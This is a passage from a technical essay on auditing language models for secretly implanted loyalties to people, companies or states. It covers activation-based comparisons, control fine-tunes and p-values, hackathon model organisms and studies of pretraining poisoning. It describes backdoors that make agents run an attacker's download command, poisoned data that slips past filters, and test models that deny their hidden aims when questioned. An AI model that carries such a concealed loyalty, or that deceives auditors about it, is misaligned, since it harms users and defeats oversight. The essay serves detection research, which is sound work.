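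*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned language models on tweets by committed supporters of the two main American parties, then compared the models' responses to identical prompts about public figures and groups. The responses matched a survey of American voters much better than several simpler methods did. So fine-tuning can give models distinct attitudes to named people, and identical prompts can reveal them. But Jiang and colleagues measured these attitudes from the models' text. There seems to be no published test of the full procedure on activations, with many real candidates and matched entities for each candidate.

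### Choices that can mislead

The token at which the auditor reads the activation affects what it can show. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the end of a name can reflect only the name and the words before it. The end of the name is the natural place to look for a changed concept of the entity. The activation at the last token of the prompt is more informative about what the model is about to do, and *Persona Perspectives* (2026) takes its probe readings there. A loyalty that affects decisions might appear only at this later point, for example after a sentence asking which of two bids to accept.

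Names that span several tokens complicate the comparison. If a tokenizer splits one politician's surname into three pieces and keeps another's whole, comparing their last tokens means comparing a fragment of one name with the whole of the other. The auditor can match entities by token count or average over all the tokens in each name. A shared surname needs a first name or context to make clear who is meant.

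Aliases and roles can hide a preference or make one appear where none exists. If an election took place between the two models' training cutoffs, "the president" may refer to one person in the reference model and another in the suspect model. A change in the score would then reflect the new office-holder. But an implanted preference could also attach to the office or to a nickname, so the auditor should test these as separate entries and not average their scores with the name's.

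News coverage can also change a person's score. A chief executive who went on trial between the two models' cut-off dates will probably score lower in the later model, even if nobody implanted a preference. Comparing this person with executives who received little coverage would exaggerate the change. People who went through a comparable scandal would be better matches, though they may be hard to find.

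The comparison also depends on the layer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for political views on parts of Llama 3.1 8B. The most accurate probe reached 90% at layer 30, and others exceeded 80% at layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31. An auditor who tried every layer and kept the one with the largest D would probably get a large value by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the layer first, using names that are not candidates. In *Don't Ask*, the researchers chose the layer that best separated their two poles, and they warn that this makes the separation measured there optimistic. They also had to divide each coordinate of the direction by its variance, because Google's Gemma 3 concentrates much of its variance in a single coordinate. Without this correction, the separation vanished or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

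Subtracting the matched entities' mean removes a shift that affects every name equally, but it does not remove a change of scale. If training doubles every score, a candidate that started at 0.30 rises by 0.30, while matched entities that started at 0.10 rise by only 0.10, even though the ratios between scores are unchanged. Matching entities on their starting score reduces this problem, as does dividing each model's scores by their spread over a large set of unrelated names.

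The direction itself may also change between the models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied two such directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's activations with an accuracy within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe. The direction controlling refusal changed more. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made the chat model refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8.

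Du and colleagues did not study favourability. A general good–bad direction probably forms in pretraining and might be as stable as the truth direction. A direction for acting in somebody's interest could be less stable, like the refusal direction, since post-training shapes how an assistant behaves. The auditor can calculate the scores twice, once with the reference's direction in both models and once with a direction built separately in each. *Persona Perspectives* takes the second approach when it places 9,493 common words on good–bad and liberal–conservative axes under different system prompts, extracting both the words' representations and the axes again for each prompt. If an excess appears with only one method, the direction may have changed rather than the model's view of the candidate.

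Perhaps the hardest problem is distinguishing favour from knowledge. A direction learned from examples may pick up something correlated with favourability, such as fame, wealth or how much the model knows. Training on a company's product manuals could then raise the company's score without making the model favour it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests testing whether a model reasons differently about actions that would benefit an entity and actions that would harm it. In the procedure above, the auditor would write two versions of each template, such as "The new rule will help ___" and "The new rule will hurt ___", and use the gap between them as the score. Extra knowledge should affect both versions about equally and mostly cancel out. A model that sides with the entity should treat the two versions differently, although ordinary liking could have the same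 effect.

### Finding edited names in the weights

Research on model editing supports part of this approach. Editing methods change a single fact in a model, such as where someone lives, by calculating a small change to the weights instead of training on examples. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that anyone with the weights from before and after the edit can often work out whom it was about.

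The edit changes a weight matrix W so that it gives a new output for one input, k, the activation at the last token of the person's name. For a single fact, a method called ROME calculates

ΔW = r · kᵀ · C⁻¹ / (kᵀ · C⁻¹ · k)

where r is the desired change in the output and C summarises typical activations. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹, which leaves a matrix whose every row is a multiple of k. The change in the weights therefore contains the activation for the person's name. With many edits at once, the rows are mixtures of several names' activations. Sun and colleagues then take a list of candidate names, run each through the original model in a generic sentence, and measure how much of its activation lies in the space that these rows span.

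The method recovered on average between 93% and 100% of the edited names in tests on three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and batches of 10 to 100 edits. When Sun and colleagues compared only the models' output probabilities, that share fell to between 43% and 69% for batches of 100 on the Llama and Qwen models. They note that regulators could use the method to check that an update contains only the corrections a developer has declared.

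In the early layer they used, the activation at the end of a name hardly depended on the sentence around it. This finding carries over, so an auditor looking there needs fewer templates than one looking at the end of a prompt. Their method for identifying the type of fact that had been edited might also carry over. Once they had a name, they looked for the prompts on which the edited model had become much more certain of its next word. On one dataset, the true prompt was among the top 20 in 94 to 99% of cases. If a politician were flagged as a possible principal, an auditor could similarly check whether the suspect model had become more certain about how to finish "The best person to lead the country is".

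The algebra itself probably does not carry over to fine-tuning. It relies on knowing the editing method, whereas fine-tuning makes many small changes to many layers and has no such formula. The experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues is a better guide to fine-tuning. In that experiment, the changed weights pointed to Musk even in the neutral control.

An auditor can also tell from a model's weights that somebody edited it, without learning which person the edit concerns. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found one small set of weights that edits of different facts rely on. Switching off the changes to those weights reversed over 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to find the set. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) proposes that an auditor who does not know which facts somebody changed can edit another copy of the same foundation model, train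 a classifier on these known edits, and apply it to the suspect model. An auditor could do the same with loyalties if a detector trained on loyalty to one principal also detects loyalty to others.

### Ten small models with five kinds of principal

A July 2026 hackathon run by the research organisation Apart Research produced models for testing comparisons of this kind. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each adapter makes the model frame one narrow topic in favour of its principal, the party it is loyal to, without saying so. For each adapter, xero91 also trained a matched control with the same recipe but without the loyalty. The principals are real, but xero91 has not named them.

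| Kind of principal | Loyal models | Loyal behaviour when the condition is met | Highest black-box detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 92–100% | 20–60% |
| Corporation | 2 | 75–83% | 60–80% |
| AI company executive | 1 | 100% | 40% |
| Political leader | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Ideology or movement | 2 | 50–92% | 40% |

These numbers come from very small tests. The rates for loyal behaviour all fit 12 prompts per model. A rate of 92% would then be 11 out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The detection rates are all multiples of 20%, which is also consistent with very few trials. Loyal behaviour was more closely limited to its intended condition in some models than in others. xero91 reports an activation selectivity of 0.5 for the model loyal to an AI executive, which probably means that half of its loyal replies came when the condition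 was absent.

To test transfer, xero91 trained a probe on the activations for one principal and applied it to the loyal model and control for another, in at least 28 pairings. xero91 included the second corporation and the second ideology to test transfer within those categories too. If a probe worked for every principal, an auditor could train it on loyal models they had made themselves and use it to look for a principal nobody had thought of. If it worked only within a category, the auditor would need examples from each category. If it didn't transfer at all, the auditor would need a separate probe for every name on the list.

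The summary published with the models gives no transfer accuracies. *LoyalLens*, a separate project by 2vane that uses fictional principals, reports that the direction for one principal did not transfer to others. That suggests the least convenient of the three outcomes, but the evidence comes from models with under 2 billion parameters and a narrow kind of loyalty. A larger model that reasons about what its principal wants might have more in common internally with other loyal models, though nobody has shown this yet.

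### Swapping names in identical scenarios

Someone without access to activations can test behaviour instead by changing only the name in a scenario and comparing the answers. One participant in the hackathon did this with *sl-organism-a-7b*, a model Alamerton released for a detection challenge. The model is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that may have a hidden loyalty with a private trigger.

The participant first asked the model directly about hidden loyalties and got only denials. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios in which only the company's name changed. For the control company, the model recommended strict economic measures and regulatory scrutiny. For the target company, it justified market concentration, softened its advice on compliance and suggested public relations strategies.

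The contrast is striking, but the participant's account gives no counts and compares the two names only within the suspect model, which is half of a difference-in-differences. The original Qwen might already treat the two companies differently, for instance because one is better known. Running the same scenarios through the original and subtracting its difference from the suspect's would show how much of the contrast came from fine-tuning.

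*c0_matched*, another hackathon entry, by bookxd, describes models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that choose among six invented software vendors. A model without a preference should choose each about a sixth of the time, while the loyal versions favour a vendor called Quillory. In a model with no loyalty, adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 percentage points, more than any conditional effect of the loyalty. An auditor should therefore change one detail of the scenario at a time. bookxd also advises against using the original Qwen model as the baseline here, because it has never learned what the invented vendors offer and cannot respond to such hints.

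Some of these models had also learned their condition the wrong way round, favouring Quillory in general and holding back when the customer came from an industry outside the intended group. Comparing prompts about the intended industries with neutral prompts revealed a conditional preference in only one of four of the models, but adding prompts about other industries revealed one in all four. The templates for a real candidate should likewise include situations where the principal has nothing to gain.

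### When the principal is not on the list

A procedure that scores only listed names will miss a principal nobody listed. The simplest remedy is a longer list, which takes fairly little compute when comparing activations. Putting 50,000 names into 20 templates gives a million sentences. At 20 tokens each, that is 20 million tokens, a tenth of what Kassem and colleagues used to train a Delta-Crosscoder. A longer list also produces more large values of D by chance, so the threshold for suspicion must be higher.

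A longer list of names still doesn't cover every case. A model knows little or nothing about most of the technical staff on the longer list. The reference model may have no concept of them, and suitable matches would be equally obscure or invented names. If the loyalty is to a movement, or to whoever gives a certain password, there may be no name to put into a template.

An auditor can also use the comparison to find a name and then test it. Diff Mining produces its token lists without needing candidate names. When Kocher and colleagues ran the method on school mathematics problems, it revealed an implanted belief about writing probabilities as odds, so an auditor looking for a political principal would probably need text about politics. The auditor should then run the per-entity test on any name found this way, using new templates, because the text that revealed the name will tend to exaggerate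 its score.

An AI agent can also search for a hidden preference by talking to the model. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the agent knows only that the model has such a preference, possibly for a food, brand, animal or place, and must identify it. The true answers are owls and Fanta. The test is suitably strict for entity implants because a session succeeds only if the agent names the right one, and "the model seems to like animals" counts as a failure.

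Probes for deception might detect an implanted preference without the auditor having to name the entity it favours. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test model that steers customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies this aim when asked. A probe that detected the false denial would work whichever entity the model favoured, though it would miss a model that had become biased without representing its answers as deceptive. The Bird Labs model behaves this way only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. An auditor who included Bird Labs in the list of entities to test, but ran every template without that system prompt, could find nothing unusual.

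## How can control fine-tunes show whether a difference is unusual?

A control fine-tune is a model that the auditor trains from the reference with the suspect's recipe (its data, settings and order of steps) but without the implant. Suppose the suspect favours a company more than the reference does. If ten controls favour the company about as much as the suspect does, the recipe explains the shift. If none of them does, the auditor has a reason to look further.

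Matched entities can't replace controls, because they show how much scores vary between names, not how much one name's score varies between training runs. They are also little help with names that ordinary training singles out, such as the developer's own. A chat model learns to name only one company as its maker, so no competitor is a good match for the developer, but every control learns to give that same name.

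Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoored models. In one of these models, the word "BadMagic" in a prompt switched off the refusal of harmful requests. When they compared the LoRA version of this model with the original Qwen model, words typical of refusals ranked high among the changes. These words ranked just as high for the control, which was trained on the same prompts but always refused, so they did not distinguish the backdoored model from its control. Another backdoor made the model bring up whales, and whale words ranked high for that model but low for its control. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that tested model diffing methods against such controls.

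A single control can expose a false alarm, but it takes several to show how much results vary by chance.

### Ranking the suspect among its controls

The auditor trains K controls on data that somebody has verified. Each gets a different random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. The auditor then calculates the same statistic for the suspect and every control, such as the change in favourability towards one company, and counts the controls that score at least as high as the suspect. The rank p-value is

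p = (1 + number of controls at least as extreme) / (K + 1)

The controls' scores form the null distribution, the spread of values to expect when there is no implant. If the suspect has no implant and the recipe is right, the suspect is one more run of that recipe. Each of the K + 1 models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect has a 1/(K + 1) chance of ranking first, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

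With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If one control differs from the trusted checkpoint as much as the suspect does, the p-value rises to 0.10. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 controls. With a single control, the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however large the suspect's difference is.

The auditor has to choose the statistic before seeing the results, and some statistics flag harmless changes far more often than others. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether a chat service is running the model it claims to run. When the test used a score from a trained classifier, harmless changes such as an added system prompt or compressed weights triggered it in 0 to 14% of sessions, compared with 5 to 7% when only chance differed. When it used the model's exact token probabilities, a change in sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) triggered it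 in every session. A statistic that measures any change between two models would have the same problem. A statistic that measures favour towards named entities should be less sensitive to irrelevant differences.

### Testing 200 entities

An auditor who tests 200 entities separately at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about ten false alarms from a clean model. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

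0.05 / 200 = 0.00025

With K controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so K + 1 must be at least 4,000. The auditor therefore needs at least 3,999 controls, even if the implant is obvious.

The alternative is to reduce each model to a single number, its largest entity score:

M = largest score among the 200 entities

The auditor then ranks the suspect's M among the controls' M values. Each control's M is also its largest score across the 200 names, so the null distribution already accounts for the search through them. Because this is a single test, 19 controls are again enough to reach 0.05.

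Comparing only the largest score in each model makes the test less sensitive to entities whose scores normally vary little. Suppose one head of state's score moves by up to 3 units between runs, while a small cloud provider's never moves by more than 0.2. An implant that raises the provider's score by 1 has a larger effect than chance would produce for that provider, but the provider's score will seldom be the largest in the model. Dividing each entity's score by its own standard deviation across runs helps, although a standard deviation estimated from 19 runs is typically off by about 17%. For a fair ranking, the auditor has to standardise every model, including the suspect, against the other 19.

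The p-value also applies to the model as a whole. A low value means that the largest score is unusually large, so the entity with that score is the best candidate. However, a principal ranked just behind a harmless outlier could go unnoticed.

Assuming that the controls' scores follow a bell curve would let an auditor test each name separately with few controls. With 19 controls, a score about 4.3 standard deviations above their average would reach a p-value of 0.00025. But that figure depends on the shape of the curve's far tail, which 19 models are too few to establish. An auditor who already has a name, perhaps from a whistleblower, avoids the problem by testing only that name.

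### LoyalLens

LoyalLens, which 2vane built for the July 2026 hackathon, uses a single, closely matched control. 2vane trained two small models from the Qwen2.5-1.5B family on the same prompts, one with answers that favoured a fictional principal and the other with neutral answers. The two training sets differed only in about 120 answer tokens.

2vane then ran identical prompts through both models and trained a linear probe to tell their activations apart. A linear probe scores an activation by computing a weighted sum of its numbers. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, the probability that a random activation from the loyal model scores higher than a random one from the control. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probe reached 1.00, a perfect separation, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal.

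The second part of LoyalLens tries to distinguish liking an entity from treating its interests as a reason to act. The model faces choices between two options, one of which favours the principal, and 2vane fits the equation

y = α + β·m + γ·c

y measures how strongly the model's probabilities lean towards the favourable option. Judging by 2vane's labels, m is how much the principal has at stake, and c is probably a cost or some other competing consideration. The constant α then measures how much the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes, and β measures how much more it favours the principal as the stakes rise.

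Suppose y is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model chooses the principal's side, and c is zero. A model with α = 1 and β = 0 has odds of about 2.7 to 1, whether the principal stands to gain a small order or a national contract. A model with α = 0 and β = 1 is neutral when nothing is at stake, but its odds rise to about 7.4 to 1 when m is 2. 2vane compares the loyal model's α and β with the control's, which removes whatever both models learned from the shared training data.

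The result was "valence-not-reason", meaning that the training had made the model favorable toward the principal but had not made the principal's interests a reason to act. This result and the perfect separation also appeared in a second model family, SmolLM2-1.7B.

The slope β is meant to directly measure the action-guiding status that *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends looking for. By this measure, the LoyalLens models show something closer to a mild bias than a loyalty. About 120 tokens may be too few to teach a loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a goal-directed disposition may need substantially more training data than a link between a trigger and a response. It remains unclear whether the probe would do as well on a model that does weigh its principal's interests.

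### Would any two fine-tunes separate?

A perfect AUC may be weak evidence of loyalty, because a probe might separate any two fine-tuned models. An activation in a model of this size contains 1,536 numbers. If training shifts them by a small but constant amount on every prompt, a probe can learn to recognise the shift whatever caused it. 2vane accepts this objection but replies that the two models' training differed by only about 120 tokens, so nothing except the loyalty can explain the separation.

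That reply is only partly convincing. Two runs on the same data with different seeds might also be separable, so it would help to train a second neutral model and check whether the probe can separate the two neutral models. If the seeds were the same, the 120 tokens did cause the separation, but the probe might be detecting some other effect of changing them. A model trained with 120 tokens of praise for a colour might be just as easy to separate from the control.

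*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems with 100% accuracy. A permutation test, which compared this result with 5,000 random shufflings of the labels, gave a p-value below 0.0002, about the lowest possible with that number of shufflings. But the format of the problems entirely explained the separation, and the model's reasoning did not differ between the three kinds.

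Shuffling prompts can't make up for a shortage of models either, because a thousand prompts run through one loyal model and one control still give only one comparison between training runs, with a rank p-value of 0.5. LoyalLens relies instead on matching its control closely to the loyal model. A real auditor could seldom do this, because it would require the suspect's training data with the loyal answers replaced by neutral ones, and anyone who could pick out those answers would already have found the implant. An auditor who compared the suspect with the original Qwen model might well get an AUC of 1.00 for a harmless fine-tune too.

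2vane contrasts the perfect score with the failure of Lamerton and Roger's auditors when they did not know the principal, and attributes the difference to white-box access. But those auditors also had no matched control and were looking for a different loyalty. LoyalLens still suggests that a small preference can detectably change a model's activations on unrelated text, which conversation alone could not have shown.

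### Detectors trained on thousands of models

Before large language models became common, researchers often calibrated backdoor detectors by training many models. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained 2,048 clean "shadow models" and 2,048 with a backdoor (or Trojan). They gave each model ten inputs and joined its outputs into one vector. They then trained a classifier on these vectors to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, adjusting the ten inputs during training to make the outputs more revealing. Because the researchers had varied the backdoor triggers at random, the classifier could also recognise attacks unlike those it had trained on.

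The average AUC was 0.97 across tasks involving images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, and the method still worked well with only 128 models of each kind. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that learned from clean models alone, as an auditor with only control fine-tunes would have to. That version was almost perfect on one of nine tests but no better than guessing on two.

That version had to learn which outputs mattered. An auditor looking for an entity implant can choose a relevant statistic, which should help, but clean controls alone cannot show that the statistic responds to implants. The auditor should also train a few models with a deliberate loyalty and check that they stand out from the clean controls. If they don't, an unremarkable p-value for the suspect model is very weak evidence that it has no implant.

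The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Teams built detectors using labelled collections of clean and Trojaned models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one of the simpler entries, which applies logistic regression to the models' weights, optionally after subtracting a reference model's weights.

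The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), gives results for this detector. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answer questions about a text, and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. It made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In another object-detection round, the detector performed close to chance with or without the reference, although a competing method reached an AUC of 0.93.

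Reese and colleagues write that detection was much easier when all the models were fine-tunes of one source, because detectors could examine how each model differed from that source. The programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, partly to remove this advantage and make the challenge harder.

However, many detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. Clean models that had accidentally learned misleading shortcuts also caused false alarms. In one round with language models, four detectors had a perfect AUC on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An implanted preference that only sometimes affects an answer could be similarly hard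 to detect.

TrojAI has ended, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. The programme had already moved away from large collections of models, and some later rounds gave teams only one clean and one Trojaned model to learn from. Recent work on language models mostly uses single matched controls, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do. Nobody seems to have published a test of an entity implant against a null distribution built from many control fine-tunes.

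### Cheaper controls

The main obstacle at frontier scale is cost. If one post-training run cost $10 million (an invented figure), 19 controls would cost $190 million and 3,999 would cost about $40 billion. For reinforcement learning, the auditor also needs the original graders or human raters to score the answers each control generates during training. In practice, only the developer could run such controls. Once they exist, the same 19 can be used for every entity on the list and for any later suspect model trained with the same recipe.

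Small adapters take much less compute to train than full fine-tunes. The LoRA adapters that xero91 made for the hackathon have about 18 million adjustable numbers, little more than 1% of the full model. Pooling their ten controls would allow a p-value as low as 1/11, or about 0.09, if the different topics don't affect the statistic. Adapters are a good substitute for full fine-tunes if the suspect was also trained with one. LoRA confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread it over many. In the experiment with "BadMagic", the control matched the backdoored model under LoRA but fell slightly behind it under full fine-tuning, so the two methods can produce different null distributions.

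An auditor could also repeat only part of the training. Starting from a checkpoint saved just before the last stage reduces the compute each control needs, but the auditor can then detect only an implant that entered during that stage. The auditor could instead stop every control after a tenth of the training and compare it with a checkpoint that the developer saved from the suspect at the same point. Comparing these controls with the finished suspect would be misleading, because they have had less time to change.

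For open models, other people's fine-tunes of the same base can serve as free controls. Because their training recipes differ from the suspect's, they and the suspect no longer have equal chances of ranking first, so the rank p-value is no longer valid. They still provide a rough check. If 30 out of 40 of them also favour a certain company, the same preference in the suspect is not unusual.

Xu and colleagues' shadow models were rough substitutes for the models they tested. On one image task, the shadow models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the clean test models, because they had trained on far less data. They still produced a good detector, but its classifier only had to learn how Trojaned models differ from clean ones. A rank p-value requires more, because the controls' scores must be directly comparable with the suspect model's.

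### When the recipe is wrong or incomplete

Suppose chance alone makes a cloud provider's score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer trained the suspect on the provider's public manuals, which raised its score by 0.2, but the auditor doesn't know this and leaves the manuals out of the controls' training data. The suspect will then typically score four standard deviations above the controls, even though nobody implanted a preference. Adding more of these controls makes the false finding look more certain. If the suspect scores higher than all 19 controls, the p-value is 0.05, and if it scores higher than all 3,999, the p-value is 0.00025.

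A wrong training recipe can also hide an implanted preference. If the auditor has to guess the learning rate and tries many values, the controls' scores may have a standard deviation of 0.2. A preference that raises the score by 0.2 would then not stand out, even though it would be obvious among controls trained at the right learning rate. TrojAI's experience with learning rates suggests that this could happen in practice.

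The other entities on the list can help to reveal a wrong recipe. An implant should raise the score of one entity, and perhaps a few closely related ones, while a wrong learning rate or a missing dataset will often affect many. If the suspect model scores higher than every control on 60 of the 200 entities, the auditor should question the recipe first. However, a missing dataset about a single company would still look much like an implant.

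### When the recipe contains the implant

If the developer's supposedly clean data contains the examples that create the loyalty, every control will learn it too. The suspect will then fall somewhere in the middle of the controls, with a p-value of perhaps 0.5, and the audit will appear to clear it.

Control fine-tunes are therefore most useful against someone who altered a training run or the finished weights without changing the recorded recipe. They work poorly against poisoned data, and reading the data will not always reveal the problem, as the cat model showed. Replacing all doubtful data with material from an independent source would be safer, but the controls would then have a different recipe from the suspect model, so harmless differences could look like an implant.

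It helps to compare the controls with the reference as well as with the suspect. If all 19 controls have moved sharply towards the same company, something in the training recipe causes the shift, wherever the suspect ranks among them.

To find the cause, the auditor could divide the training data into 20 sources and train 20 controls, leaving each source out of ten controls chosen at random. If the controls trained on a source favour the company more than those trained without it, that source is probably responsible. This could work even when the text never mentions the company. It also makes better use of 20 models than a simple ranking, because there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten include a given source, so a permutation test can give p-values far below 0.05. Someone would still have to decide whether the source is a planted dataset or ordinary material such as the company's manuals.

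## What does the comparison miss if the preference was there before the reference?

A comparison between two models cannot reveal anything they have in common. Let p be what an implanted preference adds to a model's activations, u what later training adds, and b everything else. If the preference was already in the reference, then

Δ = a(suspect) − a(reference) = (b + p + u) − (b + p) = u

and p has disappeared. The other comparisons have the same blind spot. A crosscoder represents the preference as an ordinary shared latent with R near 0.5, Diff Mining finds no rise in the relevant logits, and the favoured company's score changes no more than its competitors' scores do. Control fine-tunes don't help, because they start from the reference and inherit the preference from it.

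### Present, dormant and innocent preferences

The preference cancels exactly only if later training doesn't change it. In an invented example, someone poisons the pretraining data by planting documents in it to influence the model, and as a result a company's score in the base model is 0.40 above its competitors'. If post-training preserves the whole excess, the difference-in-differences is zero. If post-training reduces the excess to 0.06, the result is −0.34. The auditor would then conclude that the model disfavours the company, although it still slightly favours it.

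An implant can also lie dormant in the reference until later training activates it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The poisoned documents linked file paths containing the word "anthropic" to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Immediately after pretraining, the models rarely issued this command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean post-training then trained them to operate a computer by typing commands. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts containing such a path.

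An auditor who compared this model before and after fine-tuning, on text containing such paths, could find a real change and would naturally look for its cause in the fine-tuning data, which was clean. Controls trained from the same base model would behave the same way, so the suspect model would not stand out. Leaving out one data source at a time probably wouldn't reveal the cause either, since almost any set of chats teaches the chat format. Testing the base model in a format it already knows, such as an unfinished document, might work better.

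A third possibility is that the reference has an innocent leaning, which later training strengthens. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to favour each of 30 public figures. Before training, they asked the models to choose the more admirable figure in every possible pair. Figures that a model already preferred tended to gain more from the training, though the pattern was weak and became noisy in the largest model. This training was meant to create a preference, so the result shows only that existing favourites can be easier to promote. Grok 4 may be an example from ordinary training, if it started with only information about who owned xAI and ended up searching for Musk's opinions.

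Here the comparison would show a real change centred on one name, and the auditor might mistake it for an implant. Choosing matched entities that start with similar scores partly guards against this. But the auditor can't tell from the comparison whether the original leaning was innocent or a weak implant.

### How much poisoned text is enough?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data has effects that last through post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. One kind of poison made the models prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers, without any trigger. This preference was still measurable after post-training. The effect of poison meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not last.

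For a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that implanting a much simpler behaviour takes far less text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. 100 documents were not enough, but 250 implanted the behaviour at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

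For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the documents in its corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, a random sample of a million documents would contain about one of the poisoned ones. Checking samples by hand is therefore unlikely to find them.

However, the number 250 is a poor guide to how many documents it would take to implant a loyalty, because the model in this experiment only had to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A model with a strategic loyalty would have to know about a person or company and work out what would benefit them. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they did not test whether the gibberish would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

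### What survives post-training

The malicious command in Hu and colleagues' largest model persisted through all of its post-training, with a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. The models had 32 attempts per prompt, which makes these rates higher than they would be for a single attempt, but a deployed agent would also get many attempts.

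The models' ordinary behaviour did not reveal the implant. They almost never issued the command without the trigger, and after pretraining they scored within one percentage point of clean models on standard tests.

The trigger worked just as well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned to respond to paths containing a company's name rather than just memorising examples. In this respect, the trigger resembled an entity implant. But the response was a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that adapts to the situation would last as well.

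In the closest test of an entity preference implanted during pretraining, the preference was less durable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one of two competitors. The pairs were Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, and Citroën and Renault. They took sentences that praised the favoured company, swapped the names, and checked which version each model gave a higher probability. Both the base and fine-tuned models moved towards the favoured company, but after clean fine-tuning about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

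So larger models kept more of the malicious command but less of the company preference. One possible reason is that clean training rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to change the response to it, whereas a preference that is always active can change along with the model's general style of answering. The two studies also used different forms of poisoned text, and the form made a large difference in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Neither study included a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

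Given Graf and colleagues' result, the wrong sign in the earlier example is also a realistic worry. An excess that falls from 0.40 to 0.06 has kept 15% of its strength, but an auditor who used the poisoned base model as the reference would see post-training reduce the bias and might well be reassured.

### Why training records may not vouch for the reference

Even if a developer shares the reference's training data, that may not be enough to show that the reference is clean. In their main experiments, Draganov and colleagues made fine-tuning datasets that taught models to favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, even after references to the entity were filtered out. One example in the pro-British dataset only converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. The technique builds on subliminal learning but also works between models from different developers.

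The researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, and in most cases the preferences survived all of them. One defence was a language model that was given a description of the attack and the entity it promoted. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The researchers removed those examples, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest and asked it to name its favourites. Depending on the dataset, it named Catholicism in 66% of its answers, Reagan in 64%, the United Kingdom in 56% or Stalin in 22%. Models trained on clean data rarely named these entities. The filter was not simply weak, since the same kind had caught every example in several older attacks.

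These datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples unless the researchers deliberately diluted them, and the effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Naming Reagan as a favourite is also much milder than working on somebody's behalf. Because the experiments used fine-tuning, they are better evidence about references from the middle of post-training, or from an earlier release, than about base models.

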